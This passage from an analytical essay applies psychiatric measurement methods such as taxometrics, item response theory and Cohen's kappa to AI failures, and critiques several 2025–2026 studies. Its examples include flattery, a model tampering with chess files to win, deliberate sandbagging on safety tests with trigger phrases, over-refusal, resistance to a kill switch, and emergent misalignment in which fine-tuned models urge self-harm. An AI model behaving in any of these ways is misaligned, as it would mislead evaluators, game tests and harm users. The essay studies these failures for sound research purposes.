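On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against language models would have thought this scale worked. With 25 models, the difference is only just statistically significant, so it justifies caution but doesn't establish a bias. Responsiveness is also a suspiciously broad factor, drawing on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour that Contreras set out to cover. It may measure how strongly a model has learned to describe itself as a good assistant, in which case it has the same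 weakness as a p factor that reflects a tendency to give gloomy answers on questionnaires.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, are more hopeful about self-reports, within limits. They asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, such as a card game with risky choices, and then had them do the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks, about as high as in people. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. But the questionnaire was still in the model's context during the task. When the researchers used separate conversations, the correlation mostly disappeared, and it collapsed for flattery.

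The two studies are compatible because a model's answers can influence what it does next without measuring a lasting trait. In one exception, a test of implicit bias, behaviour was stable across conversations, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. If OpenAI had asked the flattering version of GPT-4o whether it flattered people, the answer would have been poor evidence either way.

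### Traits as directions in a model's activity

A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described "persona vectors", directions in this space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The recipe is short. Instruct a model to show the trait while it answers some questions, instruct it to do the opposite, and subtract:

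trait direction = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers then score a new reply by how far its activity lies along that direction. They can also add the direction to the activity while the model writes, a technique called steering, and check whether the behaviour changes.

A trait direction gives researchers a scale at the level of mechanism that they can turn up and down, which psychiatrists lack. In RDoC's terms, it connects circuits with behaviour. However, subtracting the model's average activations for any two sets of text produces some direction, so finding one is no evidence that the trait is a natural dimension. If the flattering replies are also longer or more cheerful, the direction will reflect length and cheerfulness too. Steering can show that a direction affects flattery, but it can't rule out other effects.

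### Symptom networks inside language models

Researchers can use the same tools to test a network theory by intervention. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including the network theorist Denny Borsboom, tried this on twelve models in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (2025).

They began with the symptoms of depression and mania and removed those that wouldn't suit a machine. They excluded disturbed sleep because it can't apply to an AI system, and slowed movement and impaired attention because these aren't thoughts that a sentence can express. They also excluded apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal in an AI system and so can't be a symptom there. Twelve symptoms remained, in six opposed pairs such as guilt and lack of remorse, or low self-esteem and grandiosity.

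For each symptom, the researchers found a direction in the models' activity, by training a separate small network on sentences that expressed it. They steered a model by adding the direction, scaled to the size of the existing activity:

new activity = old activity + strength × (size of old activity ÷ size of direction) × direction

The model then answered 30 questions about its mood, self-image and so on in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it could see its answers to the other 29 from the previous round, but not its answer to that one. Steering one depressive symptom for the first 25 rounds brought on other depressive symptoms, and the same happened with manic symptoms. Many of them persisted for the remaining 25 rounds, after the steering stopped, as one would expect if symptoms sustain each other.

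In another experiment, the researchers told models to respond in a normal, neutral way. A model with one active symptom complied, for instance by replying that it doesn't experience self-esteem. With several active at once, it was more likely to keep calling itself unworthy. Having several symptoms increased resistance to the instruction more in larger models, although larger models followed it better overall.

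The interventions make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but what it shows remains unclear. The instructions told the models that they were capable of subjective experience and asked them to describe it. The symptoms could persist only through the earlier answers in the prompt, and a model that continues a text consistently will keep a gloomy character gloomy. Lee and colleagues accept that consistency could explain many of their results, but not the resistance, because they regard a prompt with one symptom as more coherent than a prompt with several. The prompt with several could equally be the more coherent one, since guilt, hopelessness and low self-esteem belong together in human writing. Schulz and Scheuber's worry about extrapolation from text applies fully here.

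The decision to drop apathy from the list is still worth copying, because it requires stating what is normal for a machine before calling anything a symptom. But this is hard to do consistently. If a lack of emotion is normal in an AI system, a lack of remorse would seem to be normal too, yet the list still includes it.

### An RDoC-style grid for AI systems

The grid below is only an illustration of how RDoC's rows and columns might look for an AI system, and nobody has tested it. The rows are things a system has to do, each corresponding to one of the four cases, and the columns are places to look for evidence.

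| Function | Training or code | Internal activity | Behaviour in tests | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling uncertainty (invented citation) | What the reward gives for "I don't know" | Signals that separate right answers from wrong ones | How often it guesses | Stated confidence |
| Responding to social pressure (GPT-4o) | The weight on users' ratings | A flattery direction | How often it drops a correct answer when a user objects | Answers about whether it flatters |
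| Pursuing a goal (chess game) | Rewards for tampering in earlier tasks | Signals that precede tampering | Share of games in which it edits the files | Its account of how it would try to win |
| Keeping users' data apart (caching bug) | How the library handles cancelled requests | Stray replies in shared connections | Leaks per million requests | None |

The grid would be most useful where two cells in the same row conflict. Suppose a chatbot flatters people a lot even though its reward penalised flattery. That would suggest goal misgeneralization, whereas a reward that favoured flattery would suggest specification gaming. A flattery score alone can't distinguish the two. On the evidence so far, the self-report column should count least.

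On some scales, both extremes would be bad. A model that gives way to every objection is useless as an adviser, and so is one that never changes its answer when a user finds a real mistake. A category called "sycophancy" covers only the first of these failures.

The bottom row fits less well. Leaks can be measured per million requests, and the rate rose when OpenAI's server change caused more cancellations. But the flaw in the library was either present or absent, and the patch removed it. This seems to match Ghaemi and Ruffalo's view of medicine, that a condition can vary in severity and still have an all-or-nothing cause. An engineer who treated the leak as the high end of a scale shared by all servers might have tried to lower the rate, when the right response was to find the bug.

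## Testing whether failures form categories or lie on scales

Nobody has found an all-or-nothing flaw behind flattery or cheating at chess like the one behind ChatGPT's leak. To learn whether such failures are distinct types or just high positions on a scale, researchers have to look for patterns across many cases. Neither clustering nor factor analysis can answer the question alone, because a clustering program will sort almost any set of cases into groups of similar ones, and factor analysis will find dimensions in the same data.

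Suppose models' scores for flattery follow a single bell curve. If we set a standard clustering program to find two groups, it splits the scores at the middle, and the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. This looks like a large difference between two kinds of model, though the data contain no boundary.

Now suppose that there really are two kinds of model, in equal numbers. Their average scores differ by 2 points on each of several flattery tests. Within each kind, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 1 point, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. In the mixed sample, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and factor analysis reproduces these correlations exactly with one factor and loadings of 0.71. An analyst could easily conclude that flattery lies on a scale. A graph of the scores on any one test wouldn't reveal the two kinds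 either, because two equal bell curves with centres 2 standard deviations apart merge into a single hump.

### Looking for a peak

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to tell these situations apart. It uses the covariance of two indicators, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If two indicators are unrelated within each group, their covariance in a mixed sample depends only on the mixture:

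covariance = P(1 − P) × (difference between group means on indicator 1) × (difference on indicator 2)

P is the share of the sample that belongs to one of the groups. If the groups differ by 2 on both indicators, an even mix gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1.0. If only one case in ten belongs to that group, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36, and in a sample from one group alone it is 0.

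The analyst doesn't know which models belong to which group, so they need a third indicator to produce slices with different proportions of the two groups. For flattery, this could be how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. The analyst sorts the models by this score, divides them into slices, and calculates within each slice the covariance of two other indicators, such as praise for weak work and support for rash plans. If flatterers are a distinct type, the lowest slices contain almost none of them and the highest contain almost only flatterers, so the covariance is small at both ends and peaks in the slice where the two types are about equally common.

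If the failures lie on a single scale, there is no such slice. For example, if three normally distributed indicators each load 0.6 on one factor, the covariance of two of them is about 0.23 in every slice of the third, so the graph is flat.

Real graphs are messier, especially when most cases score near zero, as they do for many AI failures. A skewed scale can make the covariance rise at the upper end, which looks much like the peak from a rare category. Researchers therefore simulate two artificial datasets with the same distributions as the real one, one built from groups and the other from a scale. They compare the real curve with both:

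index = misfit with the scale ÷ (misfit with the scale + misfit with the groups)

An index near 1 is evidence for groups, an index near 0 is evidence for a scale, and an index close to 0.5 is ambiguous. Methodologists usually recommend at least 300 cases. They also warn against recruiting only from the extremes, because a sample of hospital patients and healthy students can produce a peak just by leaving out the people in between.

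Nick Haslam and colleagues have reviewed the psychiatric and psychological results twice. Their 2012 review covered 311 findings from 177 articles, with more than half a million participants. About 39% of the findings favoured categories, but these came disproportionately from older and weaker studies. After adjusting for that, they estimated the true share at 14%. Their 2020 review covered 317 findings that used the comparison with simulated data, and five times as many favoured dimensions as favoured categories. The most plausible categories included autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling. So most conditions that the DSM lists as types probably have no natural boundary with health, although a few may.

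### Comparing models of groups with models of scales

A second method is to fit rival statistical models to the same data. In a mixture model, each case belongs to one of a few hidden groups with their own typical scores. In a factor model, each case has a position on one or more hidden scales. A hybrid model has groups with a scale inside each, which would suit a condition such as Down syndrome.

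A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to penalise complexity. A common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of cases) − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under a model, and researchers choose the model with the lowest BIC. Suppose that with 300 cases a mixture model has 20 parameters and a log-likelihood of −1,000, while a factor model has 13 parameters and a log-likelihood of −1,010. The mixture model fits slightly better, but researchers would choose the factor model because its BIC is about 2,094, against 2,114 for the mixture model. They can also fit both models to some of the cases and see which better predicts the rest.

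If researchers compare only factor models, the best-fitting model will be a factor model, even when the cases really fall into groups. This limits nearly everything researchers have learned so far about the structure of AI failures.

### One scale of alignment or several

Petrova and Burden (2026) make the strongest claim for a single dimension in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception, privacy protection and reward hacking. In one scenario, a user wants help to polish the finances of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions Uber's early losses and then their own success as a founder. To do well, the model has to maintain its criticism. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

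Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variation. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation among models, and the next for only 7.8%. Random data of the same size would rarely produce a component even a quarter as large as the first. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, so Petrova and Burden describe a general alignment factor. They compare it to the general factor in intelligence research, and it is open to the same doubts as the p factor.

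They also report excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 out of a possible 1. This adds less than it seems to. Alpha rises with the number of measures, and 37 measures with an average correlation of 0.54 give:

37 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 36 × 0.54) ≈ 0.98

The figure therefore restates the average correlation and doesn't show separately that there is only one dimension.

The general factor may partly measure capability. Across 19 of the models, Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. That correlation means the two share 52% of their variance. But with only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the shared variance could be between 16% and 78%. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether ability helps a model behave well or whether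 wealthier developers spend more on both.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. All the behaviours are scored with 5 as the best score. In the scoring guide's example for self-preservation, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and the model scores 5 for clearly supporting human control. The negative loading therefore means that generally well-aligned models did slightly worse on self-preservation, which contradicts Petrova and Burden's conclusion that such models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a correlation of −0.113 across 24 models is too small to distinguish from zero, so it is poor evidence of any relationship between general alignment and self-preservation.

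Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more than one dimension when they included tests that reward opposite behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Most of these reward refusing harmful requests, but one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In the two-parameter version, the probability of passing is:

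P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For a model one unit above the difficulty, it is 88% if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5. The word "ability" can be misleading, because on a benchmark that rewards refusals it may mean little more than a tendency to refuse.

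Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

On refusal strictness, models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

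The evidence for exactly three factors is mixed. Some criteria supported three, and another supported two. When the researchers fitted models directly to 5,055 individual items, BIC was also best with two dimensions, but adding a third improved predictions for held-out models, and a fourth improved them further by a smaller amount. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and warn that the factor names are summaries, not validated constructs.

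*Pressure Reveals Character* tests 37 behaviours, but none with a set of harmless requests like OR-Bench-Hard. If it had included one, an over-cautious model would probably have scored well on some tests and badly on others, and the general factor would have been weaker. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on which tests researchers include.

A study of refusals fits this explanation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 61 model configurations 3,150 harmful prompts, in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, and collected about 1.9 million responses. Only refusals counted as safe, so every prompt tested for the same behavior. The largest dimension was 7.37 times the size of the next, well above the researchers' threshold of 3 for treating safety as a single dimension. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio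 was 3.31, which the researchers call borderline.

Even the higher ratio doesn't rule out categories. Eight of the configurations were versions of xAI's Grok without a reasoning step, and their average safety ability was −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole sample. A small group that is much less safe than the rest would make failures on different prompts correlate, just as two kinds of flatterer produced one factor in the made-up example. The Grok models also had a different pattern of failure: they were least safe in English, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The researchers didn't fit a mixture model, which could show whether Grok was at the low end of a common scale or in a group of its own.

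### Cases that don't fit their place on a scale

Item response theory can also identify cases that a scale describes badly. A student who gets the easy questions wrong and the hard ones right may have an ordinary total score, but no level of ability makes those answers likely. Examiners use such patterns to look for cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this to sandbagging, deliberately giving unrepresentative answers in a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every question, some only for the type of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then looked for answer patterns that were improbable for a model of that estimated ability, using a cut-off that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

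This method caught 90% of the runs that sandbagged on one type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs that sandbagged on every question, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model further up the scale. Comparing each run with the same model's earlier ability caught 84% of these uniform cases. Judged by behaviour alone, selective sandbagging looks different in kind from ordinary variation, while uniform sandbagging looks different only in degree. Both came from the same type of instruction, so whether a failure resembles a category may depend on how much of the model's behaviour its cause affects.

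### Emergent misalignment and its profiles

Researchers can use fine-tuning to cause failures on purpose and see which ones occur together. Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

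*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly. Fine-tuning must have increased the bad behaviour, both the question and the bad content must be outside the subject of the training data, and the change must not be a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition, because its behaviour is still within the subject it was trained on.

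Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items on eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each behaviour, it measures the increase as a share of the room there was to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from deceiving in 20% of answers to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because its rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets of bad answers, producing 104 versions. They also trained control versions on good answers, almost always to the same prompts. The average shift was 0.233 for the versions trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, so the shift came mostly from the content of the answers rather than the extra training.

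To see whether the eight behaviours changed together, the researchers calculated an effective dimensionality. This takes the share of variation that each component explains, squares the shares, adds them up, and divides 1 by the total. Eight equally important components would give 8, and a single component would give 1. In EMERGE, the first three components explained 77.5%, 9.8% and 4.1% of the variation:

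1 ÷ (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + small terms) ≈ 1.63

Shuffling the behaviour labels gave 7.38, so the low figure isn't an artifact of the method. Most of the variation is in how much a model changed overall.

Even so, models with the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved differently. Researchers usually measure that rate with eight questions from the original study. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned versions with identical rates, the largest difference within a pair on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on wrong mathematics both had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but the former had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination and the latter by 0.31 on deception.

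These findings are compatible for two reasons. One is that the second component, though it explains under a tenth of the overall variation, matters a great deal for deception. It consists mostly of deception, so deception often varies separately from the other behaviours. The other reason is that Domingues and colleagues subtracted each training dataset's average profile before measuring dimensionality, because they wanted to know how behaviours vary together within a dataset. This removed the differences between, say, models trained on insecure code and models trained on bad financial advice. The figure of 1.63 therefore describes how models vary in their response to the same bad training, and doesn't show that all bad training has the same effect.

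The dominant component may also partly reflect the training technique. Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B's was only 0.001. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which adds a small set of trainable weights, may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture. If so, part of what looks like one tendency towards misalignment is a difference in how well the training worked on each model.

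### Clusters of tasks

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) presents the best-developed case for groups. It clusters benchmark tasks instead of models, and treats two tasks as similar if the same models fail both, even if one is about biology and the other about programming. Saban started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. The method found 25 clusters using the results of 18 models and a little information about each task's wording.

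The clusters are not well separated. Their silhouette score was 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that tasks were roughly 12% closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The number of clusters also varied between 8 and 25, depending on how much weight Saban gave to the wording. Another setting had a better silhouette score, 0.28, but it produced 14 clusters and left almost a quarter of the tasks outside all of them.

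Saban defends the clusters with a permutation test. He shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times while keeping the cluster labels fixed, and no shuffled dataset had a silhouette score as high as the real one. This shows that models' failures are related. But a single scale of difficulty would also make them related, since most models fail the hardest tasks, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too. The test therefore can't distinguish categories from a scale.

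Saban applied the same method to 363 multi-turn conversations, using five models, and obtained a silhouette of 0.92. The higher score is not necessarily stronger evidence for categories, because the method recorded only whether each model mostly passed or mostly failed each conversation. Five models allow only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so many conversations were bound to share one, and conversations with identical patterns form tight clusters even if the underlying difficulty is continuous. In the largest cluster, for example, all five models failed all 162 conversations.

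*FailureScope* also compares ways of choosing a short test for a new model. One is to take tasks from every cluster, and another is to use item response theory to choose the most informative tasks. The scores below measure how well each short test recovered a model's true ranking of weaknesses, where 1 is a perfect match and a useless test scores about 0.

| Number of tasks | Random choice | Item response theory | Choice by cluster |
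|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Choosing tasks by cluster recovers the "true ranking of weaknesses" much better with 50 tasks, but that ranking is a ranking of the clusters themselves, which favors a method that samples from every cluster. Even on this target, item response theory did better with 500 tasks, and Saban reports that it was also better at ranking the models overall with 50. A fair comparison would need a target that neither method defines, such as which failures users later report or which models improve after a particular repair.

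### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it arranged | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | Models, by 37 behaviours | 24 models | One dominant dimension |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Models, by eight benchmarks | 134 models | At least two dimensions, probably three |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model configurations, by harmful prompts | 61 configurations | One dimension, borderline on a second dataset |
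| Domingues and colleagues | Changes after fine-tuning, by eight behaviours | 104 versions of eight models | Effective dimensionality of 1.63 |
| Saban | Tasks, by which models failed them | 1,253 tasks | 25 weakly separated clusters |

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they classify different things. Tasks could fall into 25 groups even if models vary along one scale, just as school subjects are distinct even though some pupils are better at most of them. Saban's main clusters also come from tests of ability, so they provide little evidence about flattery or deception.

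The number of cases is smaller than it looks, too. Factor analysis normally assumes that cases are independent, but models from one developer share training data, methods and sometimes weights. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with. For an average, a standard correction is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation within the family)

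When a sample includes many models from one family, patterns that come from one developer's practices can look like general facts about AI. If the correlation among the Qwen models were 0.5, to take an illustrative figure, 36 of them would provide about as much information as two independent models. The 61 configurations in the multilingual study come from just 16 base models, which the researchers ran with different randomness settings. The 104 fine-tuned versions in EMERGE come from eight base models.

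A further problem is that Petrova and Burden tested fewer models (24) than behaviours (37). Twenty-four models can differ from their average in at most 23 independent ways, so the data couldn't have shown 37 independent behaviours even if they existed. A very strong common component would still show up, and theirs is strong, but 24 models are too few to show reliably whether a second or third dimension is real. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the structure may be unstable and ask for a replication with more models.

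The way researchers score answers can also create structure. If one AI judge scores all 37 behaviours and generally gives higher scores to a polished, careful style, models with that style will score higher on all of them, and a general factor will appear. Petrova and Burden checked their judge against people and against judges from other companies, and found that the judges largely agree on which answers are better. But they might all give higher scores to the same style.

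The third factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* may have a similar origin. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. The researchers called the factor contextual harm, but it could partly reflect whether a model's refusals contain those strings. They could test this by rescoring the same answers with another kind of judge.

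*FailureScope* reports a category that arose from an AI judge's mistakes. In one set of simulated attacks, the judge decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had sent out data in all 30 runs, but the computer's records showed that it hadn't run any network commands. The model had only described what the malicious script would do. Clustering grouped these cases separately, and Saban correctly identified the group as a failure of the evaluation. Without the network records, the group could have been catalogued as a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

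Percentages of explained variance aren't directly comparable either, because they depend on how often researchers repeat each test. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with exactly one underlying dimension. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten answers, and more than 85% with 30. A study that asks each question once can therefore find a weak general factor even when the data have only one underlying dimension.

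### A design that could decide the question

None of these studies ran a taxometric test or compared a mixture model with a factor model. Nobody appears to have published a taxometric test on AI failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared using one scale with using two, three or four, and Saban compared different sets of clusters.

The easiest improvement would be to reuse the safety benchmark data. Researchers could fit mixture models that divide the AI models into two, three or more groups, using the same 5,055 items, and test whether these predict the results of held-out AI models better than the existing scales do. They should hold out all of a developer's models together, so that similarities between closely related models don't inflate the accuracy of the predictions. Even so, 134 related models are far short of 300 independent cases, and the result could easily be inconclusive.

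A laboratory could produce enough cases by fine-tuning several hundred copies of a small model with different random seeds, varying the share of flattering answers in the training data from none to all. It would then measure flattery in each copy using an automatic check for abandoned correct answers, human ratings of praise for weak work, and a measurement of the model's internal activity. If all three measures rose smoothly with the share of flattering data, flattery would appear to lie on a scale. If most copies scored low on all three measures below a certain share and high on all three above it, with few copies in between, flattery would look more like a category. Repeating the experiment with other model families would show whether the result was peculiar to one architecture.

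Researchers need to check the test on cases where they already know the answer. Models with a hidden trigger that switches the bad behaviour fully on should produce a peak, and models that researchers have steered towards flattery by evenly spread amounts should not. Psychiatrists can't calibrate their methods this way, because they can't create patients with known conditions. Researchers would have to include the intermediate models, because a sample of only the most and least flattering ones would repeat the mistake of comparing hospital patients with healthy students.

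In the chess example, each game can be treated as one case, and one model can easily play thousands. Possible indicators are how soon the model stops trying ordinary moves, how much of its written reasoning concerns the computer instead of the board, and how it describes the result afterwards. Opening the position file and editing it would be a poor pair of indicators because the model has to open the file to edit it, so the two would be related even among the games in which it cheats. A peak in the graph would suggest that cheating is a distinct way of playing that the model switches into, and developers could try to find and block whatever triggers the switch. A flat graph would suggest that cheating is the far end of a general willingness to explore the computer, which developers might want to reduce but not remove.

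## Checking whether raters agree on the labels

A taxometric test on cheating at chess requires someone to judge how a model describes its result afterwards, and measuring flattery requires someone to decide which praise is undeserved. If two people label the same transcripts differently, groups or scales built from those labels won't be very reliable. Researchers check for this by having several raters label the same cases separately and calculating how often they agree.

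### Why 96% agreement can be poor

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading for rare failures, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will mostly agree even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

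Suppose two raters look for cheating in 1,000 transcripts.

| | B: cheating | B: no cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheating | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A: no cheating | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 transcripts, or 96%. But each rater calls 3% of the transcripts cheating, so the expected agreement is already high:

0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.942

kappa = (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

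Nearly all the agreement is on transcripts in which neither rater saw cheating. At least one rater saw cheating in 50 transcripts, and both saw it in only 10 of those. If each rater had found cheating in half of all the transcripts and they had still disagreed on 40, kappa would have been 0.92.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studied AI agents that look for the causes of faults in cloud software. Two reviewers accepted or rejected each of 180 proposed labels for the agents' failures. They agreed 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53. These figures imply that both reviewers rejected the same three labels and disagreed on five. Kappa would have been about 0.60 if they had jointly rejected one more label, and about 0.43 if they had jointly rejected one fewer. For rare failures, it is therefore best to publish the table of counts along with kappa.

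Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. Both also give 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before DSM-5 came out, its developers tested whether clinicians would agree on the diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the results from 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The table shows some of the results for adults.

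| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

The investigators called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Critics had already objected to such lenient standards, noting that researchers who studied children's skin lesions had called their own values of 0.39 to 0.43 poor.

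The result for major depression was awkward, because it is a common diagnosis and its criteria hadn't changed since the previous edition. The investigators attributed much of the disagreement to comorbidity. One clinician might diagnose a patient with depression, an anxiety disorder, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another decides that post-traumatic stress explains all the symptoms, so they agree only about post-traumatic stress. Earlier trials had often avoided this problem by selecting patients carefully and having both clinicians rate the same videotaped interview.

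Psychiatric News (2012) quotes another explanation from David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force. He said that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the two clinicians may have seen the patient in different states. If so, both could have been right. This explanation doesn't apply to raters who disagree about an AI transcript, since the transcript stays the same.

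Psychiatrists disagreed about how bad the results were. Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* defended the trials against "detractors" who had focused on the six questionable diagnoses. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, called the depression figure "obviously a problem" and the one for post-traumatic stress a "historic accomplishment". It estimated that about two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit. But the editorial's example of kappa seems to be wrong. It gives a kappa of 0.46 when colleagues agree 85% of the time about an illness that 10% of patients have, while the formula gives 0.17 if the 85% refers to all patients.

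The editorial also reports that when adults rated their own depression twice on a scale, the two ratings had a correlation above 0.6. The same patient gave both ratings, whereas two different clinicians made the diagnoses, so the apparent advantage of dimensions over categories doesn't come from a fair comparison.

### The Psychopathia Machinalis pilot

In Watson and Hessami's trial of their labels, 12 colleagues who answered an open invitation chose one of three disorders for each of 20 short incident descriptions. Three rated themselves as experts, six as adept and three as novices. According to *Psychopathia Machinalis*, an average of 83.8% of the answers to each description matched the most common answer, and one pair of experts had a kappa of 0.70.

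To judge the first figure, we need to know what 12 people would score by choosing at random. It isn't 33%, because the most common answer comes from the volunteers' own choices. With 12 votes and three options, some option always gets at least four votes and usually gets more. If we average over all 3¹² = 531,441 ways the 12 people could answer, the winning option gets 5.73 votes:

5.73 ÷ 12 ≈ 47.8%

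The volunteers did much better than that, but 83.8% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because it is higher than the agreement between pairs of volunteers. If 10 of the 12 had chosen the same answer every time, two volunteers picked at random would have agreed on about 69% of the descriptions.

The kappa of 0.70 comes from one of the three possible pairs of experts. If we assume that they would agree one-third of the time by chance, 0.70 means that the two experts agreed on 16 of the 20 descriptions. With so few descriptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.95.

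The task was also much easier than diagnosing a new incident. An investigator with the full catalogue has 32 disorders to choose from, and the incident may fit none of them. Watson and Hessami gave raters only three of the 32, and some of the alternatives were easy to dismiss. For ChatGPT's caching bug, the choices were leaking data between sessions, lying about its reasoning, and hiding its abilities.

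Several descriptions also gave away the answer through their wording. One quoted researchers' conclusion that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its options was defined as "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another described a "malicious twin persona", and one option mentioned an "evil twin" persona. The account of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, ended with its fear of deletion, in almost the same words as the definition of Existential Anxiety. Watson and Hessami take the agreement among people of varying expertise as a sign that their categories are intuitive, but volunteers could also have agreed by matching words, which requires no knowledge of AI.

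A better pilot would use the original transcripts or logs, written by people who had never seen the catalogue, and offer all 32 disorders.

### How well people agree on MAST

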